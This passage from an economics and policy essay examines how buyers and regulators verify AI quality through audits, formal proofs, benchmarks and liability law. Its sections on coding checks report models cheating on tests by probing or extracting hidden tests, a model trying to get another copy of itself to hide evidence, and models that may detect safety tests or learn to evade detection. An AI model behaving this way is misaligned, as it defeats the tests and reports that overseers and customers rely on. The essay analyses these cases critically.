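The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in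 this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and can restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can also be fined for refusing access. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, though, and its experts face the same scientific difficulties as the developer's own staff.

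### Voluntary checks

Developers have also promised to admit outsiders, though they have no legal duty to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded third-party evaluators, who are outside testers working within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator might see abandoned tests, internal disagreements and early versions of a model that a yearly auditor would miss. That could help with both kinds of evidence, because the company would have a harder time selecting which results an outsider sees. But working closely with a company's staff can make an evaluator less impartial. Because these are voluntary commitments, a company could also withdraw an evaluator's access when it becomes inconvenient, unless a contract prevented it.

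Later in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that fails its audit may suffer bad publicity, but only if the public learns of the failure.

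### Who audits the auditors

An auditor also sells a credence good. A reader of a favourable report can't easily tell whether the auditor inspected carefully or hardly looked. Undertreatment here means skipping the work, and in one respect it is harder to prevent than in a garage. A car owner wants a working engine, but a company that pays for an audit may prefer a favourable report to an accurate one. The company and the auditor may then both be content with a poor audit that harms the people who rely on it.

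Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

The system already had many safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they could lose the certificate for filing inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Yet factories told the researchers that they could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

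The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
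- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

To find out how accurate the old system was, the researchers had the same agencies repeat readings at a sample of the other plants. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because a much lower figure would have attracted more attention.

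Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them. The new system therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

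The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Factories could no longer dismiss auditors for unwelcome reports, and auditors also earned more and knew that someone might check their work. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

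The fixed fee resembles the minimum price in Chen and colleagues' model. Competition had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly, and a higher price covered that cost. In Gujarat, though, the fee was combined with repeat measurements. Without these checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

The American AI laws look more like the system that failed in Gujarat than the one that replaced it. They have rules about auditor independence, and California also requires auditors to register and can expel bad ones, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 forbids a developer from making payment depend on a favourable report, yet the developer can hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The Commission's power to appoint its own experts is the closest of these arrangements to the Gujarat reform.

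A state could copy the reform by collecting fees from developers, assigning auditors and paying for repeat checks. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few frontier developers and few outsiders with the skill to test their models. Developers would also worry about giving valuable secrets to auditors they had not chosen.

Repeat checks would work well for verifying evidence of effort. A second team could examine the logs, rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model and compare the results with the published ones. This could catch an auditor who had invented a result or never run a test. The Gujarat agencies had a further advantage because measuring smoke does not change its composition. If an AI model detects a safety test and behaves well because of it, the second team may get the same misleading result as the first.

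## Code and formal proofs, where buyers can check the result

A customer who asks an AI model to fix a program can test the fix by running the program, and a mathematician who asks for a proof can sometimes have a computer check every step. Competition should discipline AI developers here if it does anywhere, because a customer who sees a failure can complain, refuse to pay or try a rival.

These are verifiable outcomes, which liability requires, though they don't make the treatment verifiable. How much a buyer can prove depends on the check.

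| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof assistant accepts a formal proof | The formal statement is true, given the axioms | Whether the statement means what the buyer intended, and whether the result is new |
| A program passes its tests | The program works in the cases tested | Other cases, security, and how easily someone can maintain the code |
| A person reviews the work | A competent reader found no serious fault | Anything the reader missed or had no time to examine |

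### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user first writes the theorem as a formal statement. Lean then accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems already proved. However, a proof can use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add axioms of its own. If the buyer confirms that an accepted proof does neither, he no longer has to trust whoever wrote it.

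The buyer still has to read the formal statement. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, but the statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. For this reason, people review each new problem before it enters the benchmark run by Lean, and software then verifies the solutions.

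In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean check.

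OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Lean would reject a proof containing such an error, but this protects the reader of a written paper only if the formal proof follows the written one.

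In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that when a model translates an argument into Lean, Lean can accept the result even though the original argument is wrong. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a different proof, which Lean accepted.

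The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

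Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the buyer wanted. An engineer who needs to know that software has a certain property can rely on the formal theorem and ignore the prose. A mathematician usually wants to understand why a theorem is true, and so is buying the explanation, which Lean did not check.

Lean also can't verify that a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten earlier results, each with a Lean certificate. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI's press release had described a decade without progress on these problems.

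When a seller releases neither the proof nor a formal version, the buyer has to trust the seller. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a physics framework whose mathematical foundations are the subject of a million-dollar prize. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct, so outsiders can't yet judge the claim.

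### Programs that pass tests

Software tests are much more common than formal proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it shows nothing about inputs nobody chose. Django, a popular tool for building websites, once had a rule that restricted the characters in usernames but accepted a name ending in a line break. Tests with ordinary names would not have revealed this. Many security flaws are similar, because attackers look for inputs the programmer didn't consider. Tests also don't show whether another engineer could understand the code well enough to change it later.

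The Django fault is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers widely used to advertise their models' coding ability. Each task comes from a fault that programmers had already fixed in an open-source program. The model receives a description of the fault and the old code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to judge it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

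OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never requested.

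The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Developers were therefore competing to close a gap between 80.9% and 100% that may have consisted mostly of faulty tasks.

Tests that are too strict mainly hurt the seller, while tests that let bad code through are a bigger risk for the buyer. OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient because it looked only at tasks the model had often failed.

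OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review assisted by AI agents judged 27.4% of them broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The engineers judged incomplete tests, which can accept an unfinished fix, to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, concluded that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

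The pass rate should have raised suspicion. In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If OpenAI's two estimates are right, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 7% of the tasks despite their faults, either because the tests were too lenient or because it had memorized the expected answer.

Few customers will have better tests than those in SWE-bench Verified. Engineers reviewed them before release, and much of the industry used them for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. Fewer people look for mistakes in a company's private tests, although these have the advantage that no model has been trained on them.

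### Code and proofs that a person reviews

A human reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a password stored where anyone can read it or a fix that will confuse the next programmer. But reviewers also disagree and miss things. When OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. At least 82 of those were faulty. The experts were judging tasks and tests, but reviewing code takes the same kind of attention.

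The larger problem is the reviewer's time. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten earlier mathematical results would cost roughly $2,000, but experts then had to work through a document of nearly 250 pages. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, considered seven of them relevant, and found that only one had a Lean check. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

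As AI makes work cheaper to produce, review becomes a larger share of its cost. A buyer who reviews less carefully to keep up will soon, like the car owner, be unable to tell whether the work is good.

### When a model cheats on the check

A model can pass a test by cheating instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

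The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if METR discards the affected attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because it has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

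A buyer who looked only at the pass rate would get the most favorable impression of this model. METR could correct for the cheating because it read what the model had done. It cautions that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

Copying an existing answer is harder to classify. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, all the models tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions, which means they had seen them in training. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the code's change history during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

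Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays figures from Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Cursor found that in 63% of the tasks one model, Opus 4.8 Max, solved, it had retrieved the known fix from the code's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had used retrieval in solving about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

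A customer with a broken program may be glad if the model finds a published fix. On a benchmark, the same behaviour leads to overestimates of how well the model will handle a fault that nobody has fixed before. Extracting the secret tests, by contrast, gives the customer nothing of value.

### Whether buyers notice a decline

Checks discipline a seller only if someone runs them and acts on the results. Buyers often find large failures quickly, but a small drop in quality is much harder to notice, even when each result is easy to check.

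Suppose a coding service that used to complete 90% of a customer's tasks now completes 60%. The customer would need about 30 tasks before the change and 30 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. If the rate fell only to 85%, the customer would need nearly 700 tasks in each period. A large company could collect that many results in a day, but someone who uses the service a few times a week would need years to do so. The tasks would also have to stay equally difficult, which is hard when people give a model more ambitious work as they learn to use it.

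One episode suggests that many customers together can notice problems that a developer's own tests miss. In September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers over several weeks. The company's evaluations had not captured the problem users described, but users' complaints led to an investigation and a public explanation. But a single user could not easily recognise the fault because it was intermittent.

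The October manuscripts were a more visible case, since experts worldwide could read them at once. OpenAI withdrew three papers in a day and revised fourteen others. Some readers reacted as dissatisfied customers might. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI, though it objected to how the company had published the work and not only to mistakes in it. Others were delighted, including the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who spoke of a new era.

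These readers had free access to the output, strong professional reasons to examine it and the expertise to find a sign error. An ordinary business that commissions a program doesn't have free access to the output and often has little of the expertise needed to check it. Even buyers who can check may not do so. Researchers relied on undocumented resellers for some of the academic papers mentioned earlier, although they could have run a standard exam on the model they were renting.

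### Paying for results

A buyer who can check the result can make payment depend on it. This is a private form of liability that needs no court as long as both sides accept the check.

The provider in the earlier example can use a low setting, which succeeds 70% of the time and costs 25 cents, or a high setting, which succeeds 90% of the time and costs $1. If success is worth $5 to the buyer, the high setting is the efficient choice, because the extra 20 percentage points are worth $1 and cost 75 cents.

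| Contract | Provider's average profit, low setting | Provider's average profit, high setting |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for each success | $3.25 | $3.50 |
| $3 for each success | $1.85 | $1.70 |
| $3 for each success, $2 compensation for each failure | $1.25 | $1.50 |

If the buyer pays $5 for success, the provider chooses the high setting, but the buyer pays as much as he gains. If competition lowers the price to $3, the provider saves money by switching to the low setting, so paying only for success can still lead to undertreatment. Adding $2 in compensation for failure restores the incentive, because failing again leaves the provider $5 worse off than succeeding. The buyer is $2 better off whether or not the task succeeds.

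The provider will also want to avoid hard tasks. If even the high setting has only a 20% chance of success, the provider loses $2 on average under the last contract, so it will decline the work. This can help the buyer, who learns to look elsewhere, as when the specialist in cheap repairs admitted what she could not fix. The buyer benefits less if the provider accepts the task, makes a minimal attempt and sends him away.

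The contracts encourage honest work only if the check rejects enough fakes. If the provider can also produce a fake solution for 5 cents, then under the last contract the fake is more profitable than honest work when it passes more than 71% of the time. Lean would reject almost any fake as long as the buyer wrote the formal statement. Fake code might pass far more often if the model can read or infer the tests.

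Contracts of this kind already exist for simpler work. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has charged businesses 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent resolves. It has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the problem is solved or leaves without asking for more help. A customer who gives up in frustration can therefore look the same as one who got an answer. To tell the two apart, the business would have to survey its customers or see whether they call again.

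Per-result payment also covers only the harm specified in the contract. If an AI agent completes a $3 task but deletes a company's records in the process, the check may still pass. Even if the check failed, $2 in compensation would be trivial next to the loss.

### From good results to good dispositions

An optimist might hope that competition over checkable work also gives developers a reason to fix the dispositions that buyers can't see. A coding agent that lies about its progress, breaks rules or damages files will lose customers, so its developer has to train this behaviour away. Because many customers use the same model, training it to be more honest about code may also make it more honest with a hospital's staff.

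Coding customers give agents long tasks on their own systems, keep logs and use the results, so they have many chances to notice misconduct. Catching it also helps the developer, since dishonest work makes its models hard to measure. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR took some reassurance from this, because if OpenAI's monitoring could detect these faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

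But a customer who relies on tests rewards any solution that passes them, including a fake. Suppose two models can each solve 70% of a company's tasks. One admits failure on the rest, while the other fakes solutions, half of which pass the company's tests. The company records a success rate of 70% for the honest model and 85% for the dishonest one. Until it discovers the fakes, competition favours the dishonest model. A developer that rewards its models in training for passing similar tests may unintentionally encourage the same behaviour.

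METR's results fit this worry, since it found the most cheating in a new model for software work, where buyers can check much of the result. But they don't settle the matter, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat even if it is no more inclined to, and the cheating took place in METR's tests, not in work for paying customers.

Stronger checks would reduce the reward for faking. If a developer trains a model on Lean proofs of formal statements that people have reviewed, the model has little chance of being rewarded for a false proof. This removes one source of bad habits, but it provides no evidence about what the model would do outside mathematics, or even about what it did on the computer while looking for the proof.

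Customer pressure over output can therefore affect a model's disposition only if that disposition spoils results that customers check or leaves traces that they notice. Customers will often notice false reports of finished work in one of these ways, but they may miss a tendency to mislead a hospital's staff in rare circumstances. Their pressure might even make the remaining faults harder to find. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

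## What AI developers owe their customers by contract and by law

When an AI system does damage that payment by result doesn't cover, what matters is how much the customer can recover under the rest of the contract, or under a law that overrides it. The liability condition holds when that amount makes superficial safety work unprofitable. A developer that wants only to avoid paying damages will do the costly safety work if

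fall in the probability of harm × chance that a claim succeeds × recoverable damages ≥ cost of the work.

Recoverable damages are the part of a harm that claimants can legally claim and the developer can pay. Suppose safety work costing $200 million a year cuts the yearly risk of a $10 billion harm from 5% to 1%. The work prevents an average loss of $400 million a year, so it is worth doing. But if contracts limit recovery to $1 billion, the work reduces the damages the developer pays by an average of only $40 million a year, even if every claim succeeds.

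Recoverable damages would have to reach $5 billion for the work to pay for itself. If only half of all claims succeed, they would have to reach the full $10 billion. At any lower success rate, even full compensation would not cover the cost of the work, and Chen and colleagues recommend punitive damages in such cases.

The formula leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as the fear of losing customers or being fined. If those reasons are strong enough, the developer will do the work whatever the terms of its contracts.

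### What the standard terms offer

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, customers accept the service "as is", with any faults it has. OpenAI gives no warranty that answers will be accurate and excludes compensation for lost profits or lost data. It limits its total liability to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

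Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) exclude damages of every kind, including direct ones, as far as the law allows. They also cap the company's total liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

Business customers get slightly more protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit most claims to the fees of the previous 12 months, even if the company was negligent. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement set a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI also promised that the service would match its documentation in all material respects.

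| Standard terms | Promise about quality | Cap on most claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | None | 12 months' payments or $100 |
| OpenAI, businesses (2025) | Matches the documentation | 12 months' payments |
| Anthropic, individuals | None | Six months' payments or $100 |
| Anthropic, businesses | None | 12 months' fees |

Suppose the $10 billion harm consists of a $10,000 loss to each of a million subscribers who pay $20 a month. The caps would limit each subscriber to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Even if all of them claimed and won, the safety work would save OpenAI $9.6 million a year and Anthropic $4.8 million. Either figure is less than 5% of what the work costs.

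Most customers would never bring a claim. OpenAI requires customers outside Europe to take most disputes to a private arbitrator, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and it forbids class actions. Customers can still go to a small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50, so similar claims from a million subscribers would need at least 20,000 proceedings. Anthropic's business customers also accept arbitration and give up class actions.

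Both companies' terms also make customers responsible for confirming answers before relying on them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), people who use its agents are responsible for supervising them and for what the agents do, including any purchases. Hospitals that buy ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and may not base decisions about patients mainly on its output. These precautions are sensible for a product that makes mistakes, but many buyers can't do the checking.

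The contracts do little for verifiability either. Business customers who pay by usage agree that OpenAI will calculate that usage, and they have 30 days to dispute an invoice. OpenAI's promise that the service will match its documentation is more useful, because it covers the service delivered rather than its results. If the documentation specified a model's numerical precision or a minimum amount of reasoning, a customer who could prove that OpenAI had not met the specification could claim a breach.

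### How much competition has changed the terms

The terms were much the same three years earlier. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI to test an argument about European regulation. The argument was that the rules would not need to cover developers directly, because small companies that had to meet safety standards would buy only from developers that gave them enough information and guarantees. Its *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) reported that none of the five gave such guarantees. They all provided their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and excluded most types of damages.

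*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the terms, as of November 2025, of six services offered to consumers in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and the French service Le Chat. No provider assured customers of accuracy, performance or stability, whether or not they paid. None clearly described the features it was selling, and all could change the service without notice. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of online contracts, reports a liability cap of $200 in Google's general terms.

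Competition for customers has brought some improvement in indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Of the five developers, Anthropic had the broadest clause in 2023, which required businesses to cover the company against almost any claim related to their access. Its current business terms limit this to claims about the customer's own data or prohibited uses. But individual users still agree to cover Anthropic against claims arising from any use of the service.

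These are all standard terms. A large bank or a government may negotiate better ones, but such contracts are rarely public. The Future of Life Institute doubted that smaller companies had the bargaining power to change the terms.

### Why a warranty could reveal quality

A warranty compensates customers when a product fails, but they can also learn something from it before they buy. Suppose a developer promised to pay for the entire $10 billion harm in the example. The promise would cost it an average of $100 million a year if it had done the safety work and $500 million a year if it hadn't.

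Suppose customers pay an extra $350 million a year for this protection. The careful developer spends $200 million on safety work and $100 million on average damages, so it gains $50 million. A careless developer that made the same promise would lose $150 million. Customers could therefore infer from the promise that the developer had done the safety work, without inspecting anything. Sanford Grossman developed this kind of argument in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

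The warranty would also keep the developer doing the safety work after the sale, because dropping it would save $200 million but add $400 million in damages. In the standard model's terms, the developer would have made itself liable by contract.

The argument assumes that the developer knows its own risk and could pay $10 billion, and that customers could prove their losses. It also implies that buyers will distrust a seller who offers no warranty. But when every developer disclaims everything, the lack of a warranty doesn't help buyers tell careful developers from careless ones.

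### Why developers cover copyright but not safety

Developers accept one large risk for paying customers. If a third party sues a business for copyright infringement over the model's output, the developer will often pay for the defence and any damages. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google among the companies that had made such promises by the end of 2023. Users of free versions generally get no such protection. Google Cloud offers an additional indemnity for certain AI services, including Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt their intellectual property indemnities from the usual cap on damages.

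One reason is that the failure is easy to prove. Anthropic pays when a court awards damages against its customer or when Anthropic approves a settlement, and both can be verified without arguing about whether the model gave a good answer. The developer also knows much more than the customer about what it used for training, and it controls the legal defence.

Exclusions protect the developer from careless customers. OpenAI won't pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored OpenAI's filters or citations, or altered the output. Anthropic also excludes claims over patented inventions that appear in an output.

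*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) gives an economic explanation similar to the warranty argument. Customers can't see how much a developer spends on avoiding infringement. If the developer promises to pay for any infringement, it has a reason to spend more on avoiding it, and customers become more willing to use the product.

The same logic should apply to safety, but several of these advantages disappear. Usually no outside judgment settles whether a model was unsafe. The harm also depends on how the customer uses the model, and a fully protected customer has less reason to supervise it. A safety warranty would appeal more to a hospital or a bank than to a novelist, so the developer would attract the customers most likely to cost it money. The developer may not know what it is promising, because its tests may have missed a dangerous disposition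 in the model.

Developers may cap their liability for model failures more because the worst case is so large than because they fear many claims at once. A failure in a hospital or a bank can do far more damage than a copied paragraph. Customers share the same model, so a copyright problem in its training data could also lead to thousands of lawsuits, yet developers accept that risk without a cap.

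Developers could still offer narrower safety warranties. A developer could promise that it had run a particular set of tests on the exact version it sells, which an auditor could confirm from its records. It could also promise that a coding agent will never delete files outside a chosen folder, and pay a fixed sum if the agent does. These warranties would not protect a customer against a model's unknown dispositions, but they would give developers some financial liability for claims that now appear only in system cards.

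### Consumer protection in Europe

OpenAI sells the same ChatGPT under different terms in Europe. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the company promises to provide the service with reasonable skill and care. Consumers can sue in their local courts. The liability cap of 12 months' payments or $100 appears only in an addendum for business use.

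If OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it still accepts liability only for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable. But a customer in Paris has rights that a customer in Chicago lacks, and OpenAI acknowledges that a contract can't remove those rights. Law can therefore change what developers offer where competition has not.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

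The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a directive from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. It expressly covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. According to its preamble, AI systems count as software and their developers count as manufacturers. A developer whose model becomes a component of someone else's defective product can also be liable.

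Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a claim under the directive. The 1985 law let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items at €70 million or more, and the new directive removes that option.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, however, and only people can claim under it, not companies.

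| Harm from a defective AI system | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Loss of someone's private data, such as family photographs | Yes |
| Loss of a company's records | No |
| Money lost through bad financial advice | No, unless it follows from a harm the directive covers |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy | No, unless it leads to a harm the directive covers |

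This changes the answer in the $10 billion example. If the harm is injuries to people in Europe, most of it may be recoverable, and the safety work pays for itself as long as more than half of the claims succeed. If the harm is revenue that businesses lose because of faulty code, the directive does not cover it and the contractual caps remain in force. Much of what customers buy from frontier developers is code, analysis and advice, where failures usually cost money without injuring anyone.

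Strict liability is also limited to defective products, meaning those that are less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could protect a developer whose model has a disposition that no existing test reveals. But the relevant time includes any period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs a model on its own computers could not ignore a test invented after the release.

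It is also unclear how the directive applies to bad advice. Its drafters state that information is not a product. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader had been hurt by following a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column's author had meant minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the victim would argue that the software was defective, and the developer would argue that only the information was wrong.

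The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write them into national law. Each member state still decides whether victims can claim for suffering as well as financial loss, and in some circumstances can restrict the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers supply non-commercially.

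In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of the gaps by making it easier to bring claims based on fault, including claims for discrimination and other harms that product liability excludes. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so people with such claims must rely mainly on each country's ordinary law of fault. De Chiara and colleagues consider the withdrawal one source of the remaining ambiguity in European law.

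### Is AI a product in American law?

In the United States, most product liability law comes from the states and their courts. The American Law Institute summarises the main principles in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A disclaimer in a contract generally doesn't prevent a person from suing over an injury caused by a defective new product, but the contract mostly governs purely financial losses. If AI counts as a product, the result resembles the European one.

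Courts have traditionally separated products from the ideas in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts, because it conveys ideas and people also use it as a technical tool.

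In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The ruling did not decide whether the companies were liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

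If other courts follow this ruling, developers will face a greater risk of liability for missing safeguards than for wrong answers. But the distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because the developer's design choices in training shape everything the model writes.

A disclaimer can help a developer even against someone who never accepted it, because a court can treat it as evidence of how a reader would understand the output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation, not product liability, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds. It found that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that the journalist had reasons to doubt the answer, so a reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault,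 and he admitted that he had suffered no loss.

### Proposals to extend or limit liability

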